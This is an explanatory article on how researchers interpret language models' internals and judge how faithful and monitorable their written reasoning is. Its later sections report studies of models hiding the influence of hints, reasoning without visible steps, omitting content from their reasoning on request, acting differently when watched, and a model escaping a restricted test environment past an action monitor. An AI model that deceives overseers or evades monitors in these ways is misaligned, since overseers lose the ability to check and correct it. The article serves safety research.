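# Explaining how language models think by analysing their internal features, and how mature explainable AI is

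## What it means to explain a language model's thinking

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Engineers write the program that trains the network, but the training process sets its weights, the numbers that determine every output. A large model has billions of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation those weights perform, and so explain why a model gives the answers it does.

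A language model's computation is a very long series of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions. A researcher who has the weights can repeat them all and get the same probabilities, but an exact record of these operations explains very little. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of well-understood code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, researchers also have every weight and every operation, yet they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

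On this view, people lack a compact description of how the network works. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that networks with broad abilities are more like Go, because so much of what they store is miscellaneous facts that no rule sums up, such as that balloons come in rubber and foil and that clowns carry them. This is a serious objection to the hope of understanding a whole model, but it has less force against explaining a single answer, which may depend on only a small part of what the model has stored.

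Even a strong AI model can miss part of what a network does when it has only the network's weights to read. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave OpenAI's model Astra the raw weights of small networks for simple video games, about 17,000 numbers, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Astra reliably reconstructed the layout of the games but missed mechanics such as which action whacks a mole in a version of Whac-A-Mole.

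In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Rerunning a model's arithmetic gives its output for one prompt, but doesn't let people predict its output for a new prompt without running that one too.

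### One prompt, layer by layer

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of experiments on the company's model Claude, includes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. These eleven words probably make about eleven tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of usually several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, which every layer reads from and adds to.

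A layer is one stage of the computation, and a model has dozens of them in a row. *J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on the website Hugging Face, uses a small open model from Google, Gemma 3 4B, with 34 layers. Each layer makes two additions to the residual stream. Its attention part carries information between positions: without it, nothing about "spins" or "webs" could reach the position of "is", where the model has to produce its answer. Its feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

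h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the same stream once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since layers only ever add, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers can therefore ask what each part put in.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one position while it runs, such as the residual stream at "is" after layer 20. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights to get a much longer list, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (a common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero). Each entry in this longer list is a neuron, and its activation is a single number. The MLP then multiplies the list by another matrix to return it to the original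 length. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "8" gets the highest score.

The word "spider" appears in the model's intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* tested Gemma on a close variant, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and headed the list in layers 22 to 24, then the list shifted towards body parts such as "legs" and "claws". Anthropic's researchers also found "spider" partway through Claude's layers on the original prompt. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

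"Thinking" here means the intermediate results that a model computes and uses to produce its output. The word implies nothing about whether the model has subjective experience. Anyone can test whether a swap from spider to ant changes the answer without first deciding whether Claude has such experience. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes no position on that question.

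### Features, neurons and superposition

"Spider" would be easiest to find among the model's several thousand numbers if it had its own neuron. Some neurons do respond to a single thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. An observer who sees a high number on that neuron can't tell from it alone which of the four is present.

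Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they take to stand for one concept each. A feature is usually a direction in activation space. This space has one axis for each number in the activation, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions across those axes. To measure how strongly a feature is active, a researcher multiplies the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adds up the products. In older systems that assigned each word a vector, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" led close to "queen", which was an early hint that directions might stand for concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to expect directions. A neuron in the next layer computes the same kind of weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a feature in one step if the feature is a direction.

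The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three options: any function of the input, a property that people understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third but said they were not overly attached to it. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature causally affect behaviour. Good evidence supports the claim that models represent some concepts as directions, but Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that, in some models, not all concepts are represented this way.

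The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with three colours in a plane. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). The three point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The activation is the sum of the directions of whichever colours are active, and multiplying it by each direction gives these readings:

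| Active | Activation | Red reads | Green reads | Blue reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With red alone, the two false readings are negative, and a network that turns negative numbers into zero is left with only red. With red and green together, each reads only 0.5, while blue is still negative and becomes zero. When all three colours are present, their directions cancel. The activation is then the same as for no colour at all, and no later layer can distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises when colours vary in strength. For example, a dark red of strength one third gives the same activation as a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue.

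This arrangement is useful only when few concepts are active at once. That seems likely in language, since a sentence about spiders seldom also concerns tax law. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress five features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

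Real models have far more dimensions than a plane, which leaves more room for directions that barely overlap. For n directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n−d)/(d(n−1))). This minimum is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, and never more than 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions, however many directions there are. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a one-step readout can identify every combination of active features if the directions are as evenly spread as geometry allows and the number of active features is at most on the order of √d. If the active features are chosen at random, the readout nearly always succeeds with many more of them, up to the order of d/log n.

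These theorems and experiments concern idealised networks. For large language models, superposition remains a disputed hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the average cross-entropy loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

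### Information present and information used

Finding "spider" in an activation shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Anthropic's researchers compare such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In one of their experiments, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, Claude's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish. Claude therefore used that pattern to choose the author but evidently relied on something else to continue the text.

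Researchers usually test whether a model's activations contain information about a known property by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. A researcher might collect activations from a thousand Spanish passages and a thousand in other languages, then fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups. If the probe also sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain information about the language. Probes can also detect information that doesn't appear in the model's output. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), they have recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, and even the correct answer in cases where the model's output was a fabrication.

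A successful probe, even a linear one, does not establish that the model uses the feature the probe detects. Sharkey and colleagues note that a researcher can successfully train a probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the contrary view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, whereas a more complex probe might infer features that the model does not use. Simplicity does help, since a complex classifier can work out a property for itself from slight evidence. A failed linear probe does little to show that the information is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

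To test whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes, as in the swap from spider to ant. A predictable change in the answer is good evidence that the model was using the information. If the answer stays the same, the model may have had another copy of the information or another way to get it. Barez and colleagues give this caution about experiments that erase information.

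### Explainable AI and the study of mechanisms

Attempts to explain AI systems are older than today's language models. The wider field, explainable AI (XAI), tries to give people reasons for the outputs of any AI system. Some of its researchers build models simple enough to follow directly, such as small decision trees. Others try to explain individual decisions made by complex models, often with methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each part of the input influenced the output. On the spider prompt, such a method might give high scores to "legs" and "webs", but it would not reveal the intermediate step through "spider".

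Mechanistic interpretability studies that step and whether the model uses the same mechanism for other animals and other facts. Researchers use the term inconsistently, and the boundary with the rest of explainable AI is unclear. Barez and colleagues require that the work engage with a model's internals and support claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't qualify because it involves no intervention, though it can supply the direction that someone later intervenes on.

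Evidence about what goes on in a model comes in several kinds, which differ in strength and in how easy they are to collect. The easiest to collect is the model's own text, including its answers and the reasoning it writes while working towards them, because this requires no access to the weights. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, produce catalogues of candidate features. In interventions, researchers remove, add or swap features and record how the output changes. Other methods translate activations into words or whole sentences, but a fluent translation can be wrong. Researchers therefore run control tests, in which they apply a method where it should find nothing, such as on randomly assigned labels, or compare it with something simpler. In an audit, investigators search a model for a problem, which colleagues may have planted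 so that the right answer is known. Reviews of explainable AI draw on many such studies, and on older methods, to assess how reliable the explanations are.

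## What answers and written reasoning reveal on their own

A user who sees only a model's text can change the input and check whether the answer changes, read the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), or ask the model to explain its answer.

Many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes the practice, looked at 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought (CoT) into a model or dataset. In 244 of them, the researchers also presented CoT as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some high-stakes fields: 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

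### Changing the question

On the spider prompt, a user could replace "spins webs" with "makes honey". If the answer changes from 8 to 6, it depends on those words. Few inferences in this field are as secure, because the user can run the same model on both versions and keep everything else the same. (Models often pick their words partly at random, so a careful tester switches the randomness off or repeats each run.)

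Like LIME and SHAP scores, this test does not show whether the model used "spider" as an intermediate step. A model with a stored direct link from "webs" and "legs" to 8 would also pass.

Reversing a question can also cast doubt on a model's stated reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions and their reversals, with instructions to think step by step. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by answering yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", and wrote a justification for each answer. The prompts contained no misleading hints, so this can happen in ordinary use. Models trained to reason at length were more consistent, but not entirely so.

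One such contradiction may be a random slip. But random slips should produce two noes about as often as two yeses, so if one is consistently more common across many pairs, that suggests a bias that the written justifications don't mention.

### The hint test

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually caused the output. Checking this requires knowing at least one cause in advance, so researchers usually plant one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning did not mention these features.

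Later researchers turned this into a standard test. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the following version:

1. The researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question with four options and records its answer.
2. The researcher picks one of the three wrong options at random and asks again, this time with a hint that points to it. One hint reports that a Stanford professor believes this option is correct.
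3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it. All other runs drop out of the count.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the written reasoning from the remaining runs and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced runs in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known result comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young reports. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain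 the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding some outputs over others. When this training led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young then scored the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgment of the hint. If it found none, three other language models voted on whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

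| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
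| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models are less open about social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, than about breaking rules. This conclusion depends heavily on how acknowledgement is measured. By Claude's judgment, models acknowledged the professor's hint less often than almost any other, but by the word search they acknowledged it most often. Presumably many models mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. Whether that counts as a faithful account depends partly on how faithfulness is defined.

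The ranking of models is also less stable than Young suggests. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranks seventh by Claude's judgment but first by the word search, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. The ranking changes less at the extremes. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last on both measures, with rates just under 40%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale comes first or second. The number of parameters a model uses for each token is almost unrelated to its rate.

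DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in Chen's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and the company serving the model may have updated it between the studies. So a figure such as Claude's 25% applies only to a particular set of hints and a particular judge. The definition of influence is also a little loose, because a model that abandons a correct answer for no particular reason will land on the hinted option a third of the time, even though the hint had no influence.

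These problems affect the rates more than they affect the basic finding. Even on the more generous count, more than one in six influenced runs contained no acknowledgment.

Readers who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers only about 28.6% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and gave them little reason to say what influenced them. The gap still matters to users, who may see only the answer.

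A more basic objection is that a true account can still be incomplete. Any readable text leaves out nearly all of the billions of operations behind an answer, and a model may not mention a hint even though the steps it does write helped produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) finds that incompleteness accounts for part of the apparent unfaithfulness. Young also grants that the judges may miss indirect acknowledgments. The objection is fair, but it is a weak defence of an account that omits what decided the answer. If a sentence in the prompt led a model to recommend a drug, someone asking why it did so needs to know about that sentence.

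### Tasks that require writing

The hint test is a hard case for written reasoning because the model can follow a hint by copying a letter, which takes almost no computation. Information passes through a model's layers only once for each token, which limits how many steps in a row the model can carry out before it has to produce one. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can do a long calculation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If a task needs more steps than fit into one pass, the model has to do some of the work in the text, where people can read it.

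In response to the hint studies, Emmons and colleagues (2025) and the research organisation METR (August 2025) argued that written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. In their experiments, when models had to work something out before they could exploit a hint or carry out a forbidden side task, their written reasoning usually revealed what they were doing.

Experiments from two years earlier give some support to this reply. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it has written. They gave a model with 175 billion weights eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. The samples averaged about four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

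In one experiment, researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and made it answer. On grade-school science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the answer was usually fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The model answered 96% of the easier science questions correctly with or without written reasoning, while on AQuA the reasoning raised its score from 28% to 43%.

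In another experiment, the researchers inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and then chose 4.67%, a wrong option, so it was clearly using the text. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order as in the first experiment.

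Still, a model can depend on its written reasoning in a way that readers would not guess from the words. The extra tokens might give it more time to compute, or its phrasing might encode hidden information. To test for extra computing time, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. To test for hidden information, they had another model reword the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. For this model, the benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the sentences.

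How much a model relies on its written reasoning does not always match how much the reasoning helps. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out its reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on that reasoning more than it did on any other question set except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on its reasoning when it is weak at the task, whether or not the reasoning helps.

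They also found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. If models faithfully write out the steps they can't do internally, people will have less reasoning to read as models become able to do more steps internally.

### Monitoring without full faithfulness

Someone who supervises a model may not need a complete account of its reasoning. A bank that uses an AI agent to make payments mainly wants to know whether the agent is about to send money to the wrong place. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect this kind of property of a model's behaviour from the text it produces. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses a wider definition in its *Technical primer* (2026) that also covers a system's actions and any other available evidence.

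*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes six tests of monitorability that Guan and colleagues designed in 2025. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's written reasoning but not its final answer, and predicts something about its behaviour. In the hint test, the monitor judges whether a hint influenced the response. In another, it predicts whether the first model will falsely claim to have completed a task when it lacked the necessary information. In a third, it identifies which theorems the first model used.

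*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. One that always raises the alarm scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases, and tossing a coin scores 0.25 on average.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Monitoring also tends to be easier when the reasoning is longer. These results are compatible with low scores on the hint test, because a model can fail to mention a professor's opinion in a quiz and still write out the plan it needs for a long task.

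*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a new opportunity for safety, but an imperfect and fragile one, since nothing guarantees that future models will keep reasoning in readable text. Its contributors included researchers from the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from UK AISI.

### Less visible reasoning in 2026

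Tests published in late 2026 suggest that this concern was justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on UK AISI's pre-release tests of new models and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The clearest change is in how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The earlier models that the institute had tested could manage only problems that would take an estimated 6 minutes. Outside researchers had suggested in September that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think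 without showing its work*.

The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the results don't show how often they would do it unprompted.

Monitors that see only a model's actions have weaknesses too. In simulated tests, researchers told models to try to escape a restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected environment, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, got past the monitor much more often than earlier models had. That success rate excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. 凤凰网 reports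 that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. Behaviour during a test may then be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, which is a problem for every method that relies on outputs.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied what affects two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful. The first is solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and the second is controllability, the ability to shape written reasoning on request. They found that models do better without written reasoning when they start from a base model with lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

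Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main aim of a language model's initial training, so companies can hardly avoid the side effect by giving up on it. One plausible reason for the link is that written text often states a result without the working, and a model that predicts such text well has to do more of the working internally.

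draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and ability without written reasoning. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that sends its activations through some of the same layers several times before it produces a token. A design like this would weaken the argument that long calculations have to go through the text, because it adds steps without adding words.

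The evidence on controllability is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but the ability fell with more training after the initial stage and when models thought for longer. The November study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, can instead increase this control. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that more control did not always mean less monitorability. The relationship depended on the kind of control and the kind of monitoring test. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies. The growth in unwritten problem-solving seems the stronger reason for concern, since it removes the need for written reasoning.

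Training may also be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty after reading it. The method uses no monitor during training, which avoids rewarding the model for satisfying a monitor and so possibly teaching it to fool one. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three.

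Informative reasoning can still be unfaithful. Suppose a model picks option B because of a hint, then writes a convincing argument for B that played no part in its choice. A reader could predict the answer from the argument but would be misled about why the model chose it. This kind of training should therefore help a monitor predict what a model will do, but it is less useful for explaining why.

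### Asking the model to explain itself

An explanation that a model gives after answering is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer than reasoning it wrote beforehand, because the model may have used the earlier reasoning but can't have used an explanation that did not yet exist. When a model explains itself afterwards, the most likely text may be the way people usually explain such things. For example, when someone asks Claude how it added two numbers, it describes the carrying method taught in school, although it does the sum differently.

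Some self-reports are easy to check. If a model predicts that it will answer a question correctly, anyone can ask the question and see whether it does. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can often make such predictions. A claim about what caused an answer is harder to check, because the observer usually doesn't know the true cause.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey avoided this problem by planting the cause inside the model. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on the same text in ordinary type, which gave a direction that represented the concept of capital letters. Lindsey then added this direction to the activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that researchers might plant a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

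After Lindsey planted a concept in Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported noticing something before it had written any word connected with the idea, so it could not have picked up the clue from its own text. With the best settings, it detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. When Lindsey planted nothing, it almost never reported noticing anything, which rules out a general tendency to say yes as the explanation.

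In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply, such as "bread" in a conversation about a painting, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in Claude's earlier activations, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to give a reason. The self-report therefore drew on the model's internal state, but altering that state could also make the report false.

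Lindsey's experiment with planted concepts is evidence that a model's report can depend on what it describes, which counts against dismissing all self-reports as imitation. But it gives little reason to trust any particular report. The model missed the planted concept in about four out of five trials, and artificially strong concepts may be easier or harder to notice than those that arise in normal use. Lindsey also needed access to the model's activations to check which reports were true, and a user who has only the conversation can't do that.

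### One answer, several possible causes

Tests based on outputs are better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. If a hint changes a model's answer but the model attributes the answer to a formula, its explanation is at best incomplete. Even if the model mentions the hint, it may not have used it in the way it describes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an argument by Parcalabescu and Frank that tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another rather than how the model works inside. This applies even to the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who edited one piece of text and observed its effect on another.

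If Astra solves a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out any steps, it must have done the work internally, unless it had memorised the solution. But a correct answer doesn't show whether Astra followed the steps a student would take, used a shortcut no student knows, or made a quick estimate that happened to be right. Testing it on more problems would help rule out some of these explanations, since a shortcut should fail where its assumptions don't hold. Some audits also compare outputs with internals. Finding out which intermediate results Astra computed on a particular problem requires examining its activations.

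## Finding features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can find a property in a model's activations only if a researcher has already thought of the property and collected labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that doesn't need labelled examples. Researchers train it to rebuild the model's activations, using only a few directions at a time from a large learned set. If the superposition hypothesis is right, many of those directions should match concepts that the model stores.

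### Encoding and decoding an activation

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save its activations at one layer. They then train the SAE on these activations without changing the model's weights. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, even though their model had only one layer.

The SAE's encoder turns each activation into a much longer list, with one value for each feature. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write this step in essentially the following form:

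f = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the activation, and each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one feature. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature, adds a constant from b and turns negative results into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the values that remain:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. Each direction has length 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss:

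L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the sum of the feature values as a substitute for the number of active features, because training works by small adjustments, which usually change the sum but not the count. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A small example shows how the two terms compete. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that an SAE has three features, that c is zero and that λ is 0.4. For the activation (4, 3), the encoder computes:

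| Feature | Encoder weights | Constant | Sum | After ReLU | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | (1, −2) | −0.2 | −2.2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Legs | (−2, 1) | −0.2 | −5.2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Spider legs | (2.4, 2.4) | −12 | 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |

Only "spider legs" is active, so the decoder returns 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.84, 2.88). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92, for a loss of 1.96. The SAE could have rebuilt the activation perfectly from 4 units of "spiders" and 3 of "legs", but the penalty would have been 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so training favours the single feature.

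A value of 5 for "spider legs" would have removed the error, but the loss would have been 2.00, slightly more than 1.96. The penalty therefore makes feature values a little too low, a problem researchers call shrinkage. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes each activation easier to describe but less accurately rebuilt. With λ at zero, the loss in the example would give no reason to prefer one feature over two. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right balance, because researchers want features that people can understand, and the loss is only a proxy for that.

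Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the total of the values. A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature's value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Both designs avoid the cause of shrinkage, which is a penalty that grows with the size of feature values.

The encoder can separate overlapping features only because few are active at once, as with the three colours in a plane. Mathematicians have stronger methods for recovering sparse features, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them because they worried these might recover information that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder does much the same kind of computation as one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model can.

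### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features with numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher runs a lot of text through the model and the SAE, then reads the passages in which the feature is most active. For feature 31,164,353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, nearly all of these passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

No one can label millions of features by hand, so researchers give a language model the passages that activate each feature and ask it to describe briefly what they share. Websites such as Neuronpedia publish these labels, and many people who work with features see little besides them.

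A plausible explanation of a feature is easy to write, so Bricken and colleagues tested explanations by using them to predict the feature's activity. Claude read tokens on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict how active the feature would be on each token of new passages. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and real activity, which is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in the right order and about 0 if the explanation doesn't help. Claude made 540 predictions per feature, one for each token in 60 nine-token passages.

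Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. A human judge, one of the paper's authors, also scored features higher than neurons, without knowing which was which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the judge could not guess what the typical neuron stood for. The median for features was 12, and the researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by the passages that activate them most, so Bricken and colleagues sampled passages from the whole range of activity. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. The token belonged to Arabic script 98% of the time when the feature was strongly active, and 25% of the time when it was barely active. The researchers care more about strong activity because it has more effect on the output.

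These figures measure how often the concept is present when the feature is active. It is harder to measure how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues had trouble doing so because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. A label can therefore score very well on these figures even if the feature misses many instances of the concept.

### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

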